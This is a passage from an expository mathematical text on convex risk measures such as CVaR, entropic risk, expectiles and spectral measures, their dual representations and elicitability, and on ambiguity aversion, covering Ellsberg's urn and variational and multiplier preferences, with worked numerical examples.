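The change in the adversary's choice of Q adds no term to the derivative, even though a new payoff calls for a new Q. Let the payoff change from X to X + H, and let Q and Q' be the adversary's best choices before and after. The adversary could have kept Q after the change, so rho(X + H) ≥ rho(X) − E_Q[H]. It could also have used Q' before the change, so rho(X) ≥ rho(X + H) + E_Q'[H]. The change in risk therefore lies between −E_Q[H] and −E_Q'[H]. As H shrinks, Q' approaches Q, so the two bounds agree to first order in H.

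If the −20 outcome improves to −19, the adversary's probability for that scenario falls from 0.559 to 0.534, so the risk must fall by an amount between these two numbers. It falls by 0.546, from 2.80 to 2.25.

The derivative formula helps when the agent can choose how much to stake. For a stake of c times the gamble, the derivative of the risk with respect to c is the expected loss of the full gamble under the adversary's best Q for that stake. It is −3 at c = 0 and 9.78 at c = 1. The risk is lowest where the derivative crosses zero, which is the stake for which the adversary's Q makes the gamble fair. This stake is c = (log 2.5)/3 ≈ 0.31, where Q is about (0.387, 0.420, 0.193) and the risk is −0.49. The agent who refused the whole gamble would therefore do best to take just under a third of it. Neither player can then gain by changing their choice, because Q is the adversary's best answer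 to this stake and every stake has an expected loss of 0 under Q.

If several distributions reach the maximum, rho has a kink at X. *A note on robust convex risk measures* (2024) states that rho is differentiable at X exactly when the maximising Q is unique. For the worst-case measure with two scenarios and a payoff of 0 in both, every Q is a maximiser. Raising one of the two payoffs leaves the risk at 0, but lowering it by one unit raises the risk by one unit. Barrieu and El Karoui show that the rate of change of rho in any direction H is the largest value of E_Q[−H] over the maximising distributions. Gradient algorithms for risk-averse agents use these formulas.

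### Infinitely many scenarios

With infinitely many scenarios, a touching plane still exists at every bounded payoff, but its weights may no longer form an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose the scenarios are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent disregards any finite number of them:

rho(X) = limit, as n grows, of the largest loss in the scenarios after n.

This measure satisfies all three axioms. A payoff that loses c in scenarios 1 to n and nothing afterwards has risk 0, however large c is. If an ordinary distribution Q had a finite penalty D(Q), then c times the probability of scenarios 1 to n could not exceed D(Q) for any c, so that probability would be 0. This holds for every n, so Q would give every scenario probability 0, which is impossible. Every ordinary distribution therefore has an infinite penalty, and the formula fails.

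The remedy is to allow finitely additive probabilities, which add up over finitely many separate events but may not over infinitely many. Such a probability can give 0 to each single scenario and 1 to all of them together. Barrieu and El Karoui state that, with finitely additive probabilities, the formula holds for every convex risk measure on bounded payoffs, and one of these probabilities always reaches the supremum. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, points out that the expected loss under a single probability that gives 0 to each scenario is a coherent measure that no set of ordinary distributions can produce.

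To keep ordinary distributions, we need to add a condition called continuity from above. It requires that if a sequence of payoffs decreases to X, their risks increase to rho(X). The agent who disregards finitely many scenarios violates this condition. For this agent, a payoff of 0 in the first n scenarios and 1 in all later ones has risk −1 for every n. As n grows, these payoffs decrease to 0, but their risks stay at −1 instead of increasing to 0, the risk of the zero payoff.

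For bounded payoffs and a risk measure that ignores events of probability zero under P, Föllmer and Schied prove that continuity from above holds exactly when the formula holds with ordinary distributions that also give those events probability zero. Both conditions are equivalent to the Fatou property, which requires that rho(X) be at most the lower limit of rho(X_n) whenever uniformly bounded payoffs X_n converge in probability to X.

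Even then, there may be no worst distribution. Let the loss in scenario k be 1 − 1/k. The worst-case risk is 1, but the expected loss under any ordinary distribution is below 1. Föllmer and Knispel state that a risk measure has an ordinary distribution attaining the supremum for each bounded payoff if and only if it is continuous from below, meaning that when payoffs increase to X, their risks decrease to rho(X). The entropic measure has this property, but the worst-case measure does not.

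Many models, such as those with normally distributed payoffs, allow unbounded losses. Föllmer and Knispel report that if a convex measure gives a finite risk to every payoff with a finite p-th moment, for some p ≥ 1, the formula holds for all these payoffs and some Q reaches the maximum for each. *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for payoffs that change at a bounded rate from one scenario to the next.

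On standard probability spaces without atoms (single scenarios of positive probability), every law-invariant convex measure of bounded payoffs is continuous from above, so the formula holds with ordinary distributions. *Automatic Fatou Property of Law-invariant Risk Measures* (2021) identifies a condition on larger spaces of payoffs under which law invariance still guarantees the formula, as long as losses are not too extreme.

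## The main families of convex risk measures

Almost any penalty gives a convex risk measure, but the ones in common use belong to a few families. All of them are law-invariant, and most have a second formula that needs only the reference distribution P and avoids the search over alternative distributions. We can compare them using the earlier gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.5, nothing with probability 0.4 and −20 with probability 0.1.

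### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level lambda is the average loss over the worst fraction lambda of outcomes. The worst fifth of the gamble consists of the −20 outcome, which has probability 0.1, and enough of the 0 outcome to make up the remaining 0.1. CVaR at level 0.2 is therefore (0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 0)/0.2 = 10.

CVaR counts only part of the gamble's 0 outcome, and this affects the result. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) first defines CVaR as the average loss given that the loss is at least the value at risk, which is right for continuous distributions. The gamble's value at risk at level 0.2 is 0, so this definition counts the whole 0 outcome and gives 0.1 × 20/0.5 = 4. Averaging only the losses strictly above 0 gives 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*,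 point out that neither average is coherent in general, whereas the version that splits the outcome at the threshold is.

In the dual representation, the penalty is 0 for every Q that multiplies no scenario's probability by more than 1/lambda, and infinite otherwise. When lambda is 0.2, the adversary can multiply any scenario's probability by up to 5. It raises the probability of −20 from 0.1 to 0.5 and puts the remaining 0.5 on the next-worst outcome, so Q = (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the expected loss is 10. When lambda is 1, the adversary can't change the probabilities, so the risk is the expected loss, −3. When lambda is 0.1 or below, it can make the −20 certain. The agent prefers the gamble to a sure gain of 2 only if lambda is above 0.875.

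The formula that made CVaR popular comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. With (t)^+ for the larger of t and 0, it is

CVaR(X) = min over z of { z + (1/lambda) E[(−X − z)^+] }.

Raising z by a small amount adds that amount to the objective and subtracts P(loss > z)/lambda times that amount. The objective therefore falls as z rises, until the probability of a loss above z has dropped to lambda, which happens at the value at risk. For the gamble at level 0.2, the objective is 5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10 at z = 0, 15 at z = 10 and 25 at z = −10.

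An agent can minimise CVaR over its decision and z together, without computing any quantile. With finitely many scenarios, it gives each scenario i a variable u_i that must be at least 0 and at least −X_i − z, and minimises z + (1/lambda) × the sum of p_i u_i. If the payoffs are linear in the decision, as they are for portfolio weights, this is a linear programme. Value at risk cannot be minimised this way. It can also jump as the level changes, whereas CVaR changes continuously. The gamble's value at risk is 20 at every level below 0.1 and 0 at level 0.1.

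CVaR also avoids the problems that value at risk has in the loan example. At level 5%, one loan that loses 100 with probability 4% has a CVaR of 80. Splitting the money equally between two independent loans of this kind lowers the CVaR to 51.6. A loan that loses 10,000 with the same probability has a CVaR of 8,000, while its value at risk is still 0.

CVaR's main weakness is that it ignores everything outside the tail. If the gamble paid 10,000 instead of 10, its CVaR at level 0.2 would still be 10, and the agent would still turn it down. CVaR is also hard to estimate at small levels, because at level 0.01 only 10 of 1000 ordinary samples enter the average. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) addresses this by sampling bad outcomes more often and correcting for the oversampling.

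### Entropic risk

The entropic risk measure, (1/beta) log E[exp(−beta X)], gave the gamble a risk of 2.80 at beta = 0.1. For small beta it is close to

−E[X] + (beta/2) Var(X).

The gamble's variance is 81, so at beta = 0.01 this approximation gives −2.595, and the exact value is −2.577. As beta tends to 0, the risk tends to −3, the risk-neutral value. For large beta, the risk is close to 20 − (log 10)/beta, which is 17.70 at beta = 1. It tends to the worst-case value of 20 as beta grows. The agent prefers the sure 2 once beta exceeds about 0.022.

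For normally distributed payoffs, the variance formula is exact at every beta. Föllmer and Schied note that CVaR instead adds a multiple of the standard deviation for these payoffs.

The entropic risks of independent payoffs add up, because the expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations. Two desks holding independent copies of the gamble have a joint risk of 5.60, compared with 17.80 if both hold the same copy. The entropic measure is also essentially the only law-invariant convex risk measure that stays consistent over time, which explains much of its popularity in control.

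However, entropic risk is extremely sensitive to rare disasters. Suppose a loss of 200 replaces the 0 outcome with probability one in a million. CVaR at level 0.2 rises from 10 to 10.001, but entropic risk at beta = 0.1 rises from 2.80 to 61.87, because exp(20) is about 485 million. An analyst could not tell from a data set of ordinary size whether that one-in-a-million event exists. If losses have tails heavier than exponential, as lognormal losses do, the entropic risk is infinite for every beta. An exponentially distributed loss with mean 10 has an entropic risk of 13.9 at beta = 0.05 and infinite entropic risk from beta = 0.1 upwards. CVaR is finite for any loss with a finite mean.

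### Entropic value at risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced a coherent relative of the entropic measure in 2011. Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, give its formula for costs. For payoffs it becomes

EVaR(X) = inf over beta > 0 of { (1/beta) log E[exp(−beta X)] + (1/beta) log(1/lambda) }.

The infimum makes the risk measure positively homogeneous, since doubling the payoff and halving beta doubles the expression in braces. The penalty is 0 for every Q whose relative entropy with respect to P is at most log(1/lambda), and infinite otherwise. For any Q with zero penalty, the entropic risk at any beta is at least E_Q[−X] − log(1/lambda)/beta, so the expression in braces is at least E_Q[−X].

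Entropic value at risk is never below CVaR at the same level. If Q multiplies no probability by more than 1/lambda, then log(q/p) is at most log(1/lambda) in every scenario. The relative entropy is the average of log(q/p) under Q, so it is also at most log(1/lambda). The adversary can therefore choose any distribution allowed under CVaR, and some others. For the gamble at level 0.2, it chooses roughly Q = (0.03, 0.12, 0.85), and the risk is about 16.8, compared with a CVaR of 10.

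Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is useful when a payoff is the sum of many independent parts. For 20 parts with 10 possible values each, computing CVaR exactly can require summing over 10^20 combinations, whereas the exponential expectation in EVaR factorises into 20 sums of 10 terms each. But EVaR, like the entropic risk measure, is infinite for heavy-tailed losses.

### Optimised certainty equivalents

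CVaR and entropic risk are both special cases of a construction that Ben‐Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, had first proposed in 1986. Take a concave, non-decreasing utility function u with u(0) = 0 and u(t) ≤ t for every t. The agent may add a sure amount z to its payoff at a cost of z, and chooses the best z:

rho(X) = inf over z of { z − E[u(X + z)] }.

The negative of this risk is the optimised certainty equivalent. Its penalty is a phi-divergence, which measures how far the ratios q_i/p_i are from 1:

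D(Q) = sum over i of p_i phi(q_i/p_i), where phi(y) = sup over t of { u(t) − ty }.

One direction of the proof follows from the definition of phi, which gives u(t) ≤ phi(y) + ty for all t and y. Setting t = X_i + z and y = q_i/p_i and averaging under P gives E[u(X + z)] ≤ D(Q) + E_Q[X] + z, so z − E[u(X + z)] is at least E_Q[−X] − D(Q) for every z and Q. The other direction, and therefore equality, follows from convex duality.

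The two special cases differ only in u:

- If u(t) is t/lambda for negative t and 0 otherwise, the formula for rho is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The function phi is 0 up to 1/lambda and infinite beyond, which is the CVaR penalty. The best z is the value at risk.
- If u(t) = (1 − exp(−beta t))/beta, the best z is the entropic risk itself, and so is the minimum. Here phi(y) = (y log y − y + 1)/beta, which sums to the relative entropy divided by beta.

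A quadratic utility fixes the mean-variance measure. Let u(t) = t − t²/2 up to its peak at t = 1, and u(t) = 1/2 after that. Then phi(y) = (y − 1)²/2, and the measure equals −E[X] + ½ Var(X) whenever the payoff's spread is small enough. The free ticket that pays 10 on heads had a mean-variance risk of 7.5. Its risk is now −0.5, the same risk that a mean-variance agent could reach by throwing away 8 of the 10.

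These measures are easy to compute because the problem is convex and has a single variable, z. It is harder to choose u, which is not a utility function in Bernoulli's sense because the agent applies it to the payoff after adding z and not to its wealth.

### Utility-based shortfall risk

The shortfall measures of Föllmer and Schied start from a rule about which payoffs to accept. Choose an increasing, convex loss function l and a threshold r. The risk is the smallest m for which

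E[l(−X − m)] ≤ r.

The left side falls as m rises, so a computer finds m by bisection. Lacker (2015), in *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences*, treats the penalty as a divergence between Q and P. In general form it is

D(Q) = inf over t > 0 of (1/t) { r + sum over i of p_i l*(t q_i/p_i) },

where l*(y) = sup over x of { xy − l(x) }. With l(x) = exp(beta x) and r = 1, this is the entropic measure again, and the infimum falls at t = beta.

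Other loss functions are less sensitive to rare, extreme losses. If l(x) is the square of (1 + x/10)^+ and r = 1, the gamble has a risk of 2.34, close to the entropic 2.80, but adding the one-in-a-million loss of 200 raises the risk by less than 0.01. This measure is finite for every payoff with finite variance.

Setting r = 0 and giving l slope k ≥ 1 for losses and slope 1 for gains produces a coherent measure. The agent accepts a payoff if its expected gain is at least k times its expected loss. The gamble has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 2, so agents with k up to 2.5 accept it. With k = 4, its risk is 2.31. Statisticians call the corresponding certainty equivalent an expectile. The adversary may pick any Q for which the largest ratio q_i/p_i is at most k times the smallest. For the gamble with k = 4, it picks about (0.385, 0.308, 0.308).

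### Mean-semideviation

Variance counts good luck as risk, and an obvious remedy is to count only the shortfalls below the mean. The mean-semideviation measure (of order 1) is

rho(X) = −E[X] + kappa E[(E[X] − X)^+].

The gamble has mean 3, and its average shortfall below the mean is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 3.5. With kappa = 1 the risk is 0.5, so the agent narrowly declines. The order-2 version replaces the average shortfall with the square root of the average squared shortfall, which is 7.52 for this gamble, and gives a risk of 4.52.

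Both versions are coherent when kappa is between 0 and 1, but monotonicity fails when kappa is above 1. For example, a free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 has mean 1 and an average shortfall of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With kappa = 1.5, its risk is −1 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.35, so the agent would pay to get rid of it. For any kappa above 1, a ticket with a small enough chance of winning also has positive risk.

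The limit on kappa also limits how cautious the agent can be. The order-1 adversary chooses a number h_i between 0 and 1 for each scenario and multiplies its probability by 1 + kappa(h_i − E[h]), so it can never more than double a probability. For the gamble with kappa = 1, it chooses Q = (0.25, 0.6, 0.15), which raises the probability of the disaster only from 0.10 to 0.15. This measure suits someone who wants a simple trade-off between the mean and the downside and is not very worried about catastrophe.

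### Spectral measures and the Kusuoka representation

An agent who thinks CVaR gives too little weight to gains can mix it with the mean. Half CVaR at level 0.2 plus half −E[X], which is CVaR at level 1, gives the gamble a risk of (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5, and a larger prize now lowers the risk. Weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels are called spectral risk measures. Equivalently, the agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and takes a weighted average of the losses, with weights that never increase in that order. In the example, the weight is 3 on the worst fifth and 0.5 on the rest.

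Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, recall that spectral measures are exactly the law-invariant coherent measures for which the risk of two payoffs combined equals the sum of their separate risks whenever the payoffs rise and fall together. This requirement is sensible because such payoffs do not diversify each other.

Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent measure is a worst case over a set of spectral measures. Later work extended this to convex measures:

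rho(X) = sup over mu of { the average of CVaR at level lambda, with lambda drawn from mu, minus a penalty for mu }.

Here mu is a probability distribution over levels between 0 and 1. Hamel states the result for bounded payoffs on probability spaces without atoms. Mean-semideviation of order 1 shows how it works. The adversary does best by setting h to 1 on the worst share t of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, so

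rho(X) = max over t of { (1 − kappa t)(−E[X]) + kappa t × CVaR of X at level t }.

For the gamble with kappa = 1, the best t is 0.5. CVaR is 4 there, so the formula gives 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, as before.

Therefore, if the CVaR of X is at most that of Y at every level, every law-invariant convex measure gives X at most the risk of Y. These measures can disagree about which is riskier only when the CVaR curves cross, as they do for the gamble and the sure 2 at level 0.875.

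### Which measures a score can elicit

A quantity is elicitable if only the correct forecast minimises the expected value of some score. For example, mean temperature is elicitable because only the true mean minimises the expected squared error. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, explains that such a score lets a bank rank competing forecasting methods by their average scores on past data. Regression and learning algorithms that estimate risk from samples also rely on scores.

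Value at risk is elicitable. The expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, z + (1/lambda)(−X − z)^+, is a score for it if the quantile is unique. CVaR is not elicitable, as the gamble shows. At level 0.2, both the gamble and a sure loss of 10 have a CVaR of 10, so if a score for CVaR existed, the forecast 10 would minimise the expected score in both cases. If a fair coin decides which of the two the agent gets, the expected score is the average of their expected scores, so 10 would minimise it again. But the mixture loses 20 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.5, so its CVaR, the average loss over its worst fifth, is (0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 10)/0.2 = 12.5. Ziegel credits the general form of this argument to Osband, and shows that no spectral measure except −E[X] is elicitable.

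Value at risk and CVaR together are elicitable, as Fissler and Ziegel proved under mild conditions on the distributions. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) traces this to the fact that value at risk minimises an expected score and CVaR is the minimum. When CVaR is positive, one joint score for a forecast z of value at risk and a forecast c of CVaR is

log c + (1/c) { z + (1/lambda)(−X − z)^+ }.

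For any c, the expected score is lowest when z is the value at risk. The expected value of the expression in braces is then the true CVaR, C, and log c + C/c is lowest at c = C. With a wrong z, that expected value would exceed C and the best c would be too high, which is why a CVaR forecast needs a value-at-risk forecast beside it. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) uses joint scores to test whether one forecasting method is better than another, whereas traditional backtests only test whether a given method is correct.

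Among convex measures, only shortfall measures can be elicitable on their own, and among coherent ones only expectiles. For the entropic measure, *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) gives a score equal to the squared difference between exp(beta m) and exp(−beta X), where m is the forecast and X the payoff. The score for expectiles is a squared error that counts k times as much when the loss exceeds the forecast. Expectiles have the drawback, noted in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), that the risks of payoffs that rise and fall together do not add up to the risk of the total payoff, so an expectile can reward diversification where there is none.

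In the table, q and p are a scenario's probabilities under Q and P, and H is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P. Each coherent measure has a penalty of 0 on the set shown and infinity outside it.

| Measure | Risk of X | Penalty D(Q) | Coherent? | Elicitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | min over z of z + E[(−X − z)^+]/lambda | 0 if q ≤ p/lambda everywhere | Yes | Only with value at risk |
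| Entropic | (1/beta) log E[exp(−beta X)] | H/beta | No | Yes |
| Entropic value at risk | inf over beta of entropic risk + log(1/lambda)/beta | 0 if H ≤ log(1/lambda) | Yes | No |
| Optimised certainty equivalent (negative of) | inf over z of z − E[u(X + z)] | sum of p phi(q/p) | Only for some u, as in CVaR | Only in special cases, such as entropic risk |
| Shortfall | smallest m with E[l(−X − m)] ≤ r | inf over t of (1/t){r + sum of p l*(tq/p)} | Only for expectiles | Yes, if l is strictly increasing |
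| Expectile | m at which k E[(−X − m)^+] = E[(X + m)^+] | 0 if the largest q/p is at most k times the smallest | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-semideviation, order 1, kappa from 0 to 1 | −E[X] + kappa E[(E[X] − X)^+] | 0 if q/p = 1 + kappa(h − E[h]) with h between 0 and 1 | Yes | Only if kappa = 0 |
| Spectral | average of CVaR over levels drawn from mu | 0 if Q is a matching average of distributions allowed by CVaR at each level | Yes | Only −E[X] |

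## Aversion to risk or distrust of the probabilities

An agent can assign the gamble its entropic risk of 2.80 either because it trusts P but dislikes a wide spread of outcomes, or because it does not mind the spread but suspects that P is wrong.

Economists use the word "risk" when the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" when they are not. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021), each model gives one probability distribution, so an agent who knows the right model faces only risk, and an agent who is unsure which model is right also faces ambiguity. Föllmer and Schied interpret the dual representation in terms of ambiguity. The distributions Q are candidate models, and the agent takes a model less seriously the higher its penalty.

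### Where expected utility and cash invariance meet

Among expected-utility agents, only those with linear or exponential utility have a cash-invariant certainty equivalent, so only they can agree with a convex risk measure on every payoff.

Suppose a utility function u gives a cash-invariant certainty equivalent. Adding a sure amount k to two payoffs then never changes which of them the agent prefers, so the functions u(x) and u(x + k) rank all payoffs in the same way. Utility functions that rank all payoffs alike differ only in their scale and zero point. Hence, for each k, there are numbers a(k) > 0 and b(k) with

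u(x + k) = a(k) u(x) + b(k) for every x.

An increasing function has a derivative somewhere, and this equation then gives it one everywhere. Differentiating with respect to x gives u'(x + k) = a(k) u'(x), and setting x = 0 gives a(k) = u'(k)/u'(0). Write g(x) for u'(x)/u'(0). Then

g(x + k) = g(x) g(k).

The only such functions that can be derivatives are the exponentials, g(x) = exp(−beta x). If beta is 0, u is linear and the agent is risk-neutral. If beta is positive, u is −exp(−beta x) up to scale, and the certainty equivalent is minus the entropic risk. If beta is negative, the agent seeks risk, which convexity rules out.

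Every other convex risk measure therefore departs from expected utility under P, even if the agent trusts P completely. An expected-utility agent who is indifferent between two payoffs is also indifferent between either payoff and a coin toss that decides which one they receive. CVaR violates this property. In the example that showed CVaR is not elicitable, the two payoffs had the same CVaR, but the coin toss between them had a higher one.

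### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment is the standard argument that people treat ambiguity differently from risk. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on the color of one drawn ball pays 10 if it wins. Ellsberg expected people to prefer betting on black to betting on red, but also to prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow".

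No single distribution fits both choices. The preference for black over red requires P(black) > P(red), but the other preference requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(red) > P(black). Experiments have mostly confirmed Ellsberg's prediction for gains, although in some experiments people seek ambiguity when they face losses.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a model in 1989 that allows both choices. In their model, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set of distributions and values an option at its lowest expected utility over that set. Suppose the agent thinks that the urn contains between 20 and 60 red balls, and that its utility is linear:

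| Bet | Probability of winning | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1.67 |
| Black or yellow | 1/2 to 5/6 | 5.00 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

The agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Adding yellow to both bets helps the bet on red more than the bet on black. Every ball that is neither red nor black is yellow, so the uncertainty about the number of red balls cancels out.

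### Which axiom has to go

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, compare the axioms of expected utility with those of its rivals. All the theories require a complete and transitive ranking, monotonicity and continuity. They differ on independence, the axiom that if f is at least as good as g, then mixing each with any third option h in the same proportion preserves the ranking. Ellsberg's choices violate it. Let f, g and h be the bets on black, red and yellow. In the example, f beats g, but an equal mix of f and h has a worst case of 2.5, against 3.33 for an equal mix of g and h.

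Maxmin agents satisfy independence only when h is a sure outcome, which cannot hedge anything. They also satisfy an axiom called uncertainty aversion: if an agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, keep uncertainty aversion and weaken independence again. They require only that replacing one sure outcome in the mixtures by another leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the proportions stay the same. The result is the class of variational preferences, in which the agent maximises

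min over Q of { E_Q[u(X)] + D(Q) }.

This criterion equals −rho(u(X)) for a convex risk measure rho. The uncertainty aversion axiom corresponds to quasi-convexity of rho, the weakest form of the independence axiom corresponds to cash invariance, and the form used in the maxmin model corresponds to cash invariance together with positive homogeneity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof therefore shows that their agent evaluates utilities by the negative of a coherent risk measure.

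In the economists' version, as Maccheroni and colleagues interpret it, u represents the agent's attitude to risk and D its attitude to ambiguity, so an agent can have either kind of aversion without the other. Cash invariance now applies to utility instead of money. Xue's (2012) *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion* relaxes this invariance, so that people become more willing to bear uncertainty as they get richer. Variational preferences are the members of Xue's class whose aversion to uncertainty stays constant as wealth changes.

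Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already proposed multiplier preferences in 2001, for economists who have a best-guess model but do not fully trust it. Their penalty is theta times the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, so theta is 1/beta. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, found that Savage's sure-thing principle separates them from other variational preferences. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome does not affect their ranking. Multiplier preferences obey it because E[exp(−u(X)/theta)] is a sum over scenarios, and equal terms cancel. Conversely, an agent who obeys the principle must rank options by the expectation of some function of their utility, and the equation for u(x + k) then leaves only the linear and exponential functions.

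With linear u, these preferences cover ground that is familiar from the risk measures:

| Preferences | Penalty D(Q) | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 at P, infinite elsewhere | −E[X] |
| Maxmin | 0 on a closed convex set, infinite outside it | Coherent |
| Constraint (also from Hansen and Sargent) | 0 if the relative entropy is at most eta, infinite otherwise | Entropic value at risk, with eta = log(1/lambda) |
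| Multiplier | theta × relative entropy | Entropic, with beta = 1/theta |
| Variational | Any convex penalty with minimum 0, up to a continuity condition | Convex |

### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only if nothing happens between decisions. The agent who thinks the urn contains 20 to 60 red balls, for example, bets on red or black and wins 10 if the ball is either yellow or the colour it chose. In advance it prefers to bet on red, because the worst-case expected payoff is 6.67 for "red or yellow" and 5 for "black or yellow".

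Suppose the agent learns, before it bets, that the ball is not yellow. It applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set, so the probability of black lies between 0.4 and 0.67, and that of red between 0.33 and 0.6. The worst-case expected payoff is now 4 for black and 3.33 for red, so the agent wants to switch to black.

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the agent can pay in advance to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. Suppose it pays, and yellow is then ruled out. If it sticks to its plan, it bets on red, but had yellow paid nothing, it would have planned to bet on black. Its bet therefore depends on money it has already spent, even though that money affects none of the remaining payoffs.

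An agent that knows it cannot stick to its plan expects to end up with "black or yellow" if it is told whether the ball is yellow, so it would pay up to 1.67 not to be told. An agent that does not foresee the switch does even worse. If it starts with the bet on red and pays 0.5 to change to black, it ends up with the "black or yellow" bet, which it could have had for free at the start.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that turning down free information reflects a trade-off between the value of information and that of commitment. This fits the example, where the news about yellow would do the agent no harm if it could commit to betting on red. The 1.67 is therefore what the agent gives up to avoid a later choice that it disagrees with now. This makes the behaviour understandable, but an agent that cannot commit still has to give up that amount.

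Another reply is to enlarge the set of distributions until the conflict disappears, by combining every probability of yellow in the set with every updated probability of black. The price is high here. The enlarged set gives black a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.56, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. The worst case of "red or yellow" drops to 4.44 while that of "black or yellow" stays at 5, so Ellsberg's second choice disappears too. (Cheridito and Kupper (2010), in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*, connect risk measures with the dynamic form of variational preferences, which avoids such conflicts by construction.)

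Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer to treat Ellsberg's choices as a mistake. They argue that outside the laboratory an opponent can often manipulate the odds, so it is wise to avoid betting on an urn that somebody else has filled. People carry this habit over to experiments where nobody is manipulating anything. Nehring finds their critique ambivalent, because they seem to doubt the notion of ambiguity as well as the models of aversion to it. He also sees a weakness in models that treat ambiguity as a matter of taste, because the aversion tends to obscure the ambiguity.

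The objection weakens the claim that Ellsberg-type preferences are simply rational, but it gives no reason to trust a doubtful P. It also applies when the probabilities are known, since an agent that uses CVaR can still come to reject its own plan.

### What choices can reveal

In a single problem with a fixed P, the two agents with an entropic risk of 2.80 for the gamble make the same choices whatever the payoffs. Telling them apart requires a second source of uncertainty. Strzalecki uses two urns with 100 balls each. Urn I contains red and black balls in unknown proportion, and urn II contains 50 of each. Most people are indifferent between the colours within each urn, but would rather bet on urn II.

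Let a bet on red pay 10, and let both agents start from a probability of one half for urn I. The risk-averse agent with beta = 0.1 values the bet at

−10 log(0.5 e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ 3.80

for either urn. The agent with linear utility who distrusts only its probabilities for urn I, with theta = 10, also values that bet at 3.80, but it values the bet on urn II at the full 5. It would pay up to 1.20 to switch urns.

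Its risk measure assigns −3.80 and −5 to two bets that have the same distribution under P, so it is not law-invariant. Law-invariant measures, including CVaR and the entropic measure, cannot represent distrust of only one urn.

People may have both kinds of aversion, and Strzalecki shows how to measure them separately. The value of the bet on the known urn determines u, and the value of the bet on the unknown urn then determines theta. Suppose someone values the first bet at 4.38 and the second at 3.80. If u is exponential, the first value gives a beta of 0.05 for known risks. If u is also scaled to have slope 1 at a payoff of zero, the second value gives a theta of about 16.

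The two-urn experiment shows that people treat the urns differently, but not why. An agent who distrusts the probabilities for urn I makes exactly the same choices as one who is sure that urn I is half red but dislikes spread from urn I more than spread from urn II. Strzalecki proves that these two descriptions of a multiplier agent are equivalent.

The three-colour urn is more informative. No agent who ranks bets by their probability of winning under a single distribution would make Ellsberg's choices there. Neither would a multiplier agent that may distort the probabilities of all three colours, because it obeys the sure-thing principle. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and the principle makes that difference irrelevant.

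An agent's choices may also not determine the penalty uniquely. If all utilities lie between 0 and 10, an agent that gives some distribution a penalty of 10 behaves like one that rules it out, because expected utility plus penalty under that distribution is never below 10. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues show that the penalty is unique when utility is unbounded, and otherwise lies between a smallest and a largest one.

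Another test is to change the evidence behind P while keeping P the same. If more data confirm P, a person who doubted the probabilities should become less cautious, while a person who already knew them has no reason to choose differently. Blesch and Eisenhauer build this effect into their method by letting the adversary choose only distributions that the data do not reject at a chosen confidence level, a set that shrinks as data accumulate.

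The agent still has to choose the confidence level. They illustrate this with an agent who draws 50 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and guesses the share of black balls. The payment is 1 minus the squared error. The agent can guess the share in the sample, or more cautiously move that guess a tenth of the way towards one half. If the true share is 0.4, the cautious rule has the smaller expected squared error, 0.0040 against 0.0048. If the true share is 0.1, its expected squared error is larger, 0.0031 against 0.0018. The cautious rule is better in the worst case over all possible shares, but the sample share is better on average if all shares are equally likely. An agent can therefore use data to decide which distributions are plausible, but must still judge how much to give up for protection against the worst of them.

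## Risk judged over time

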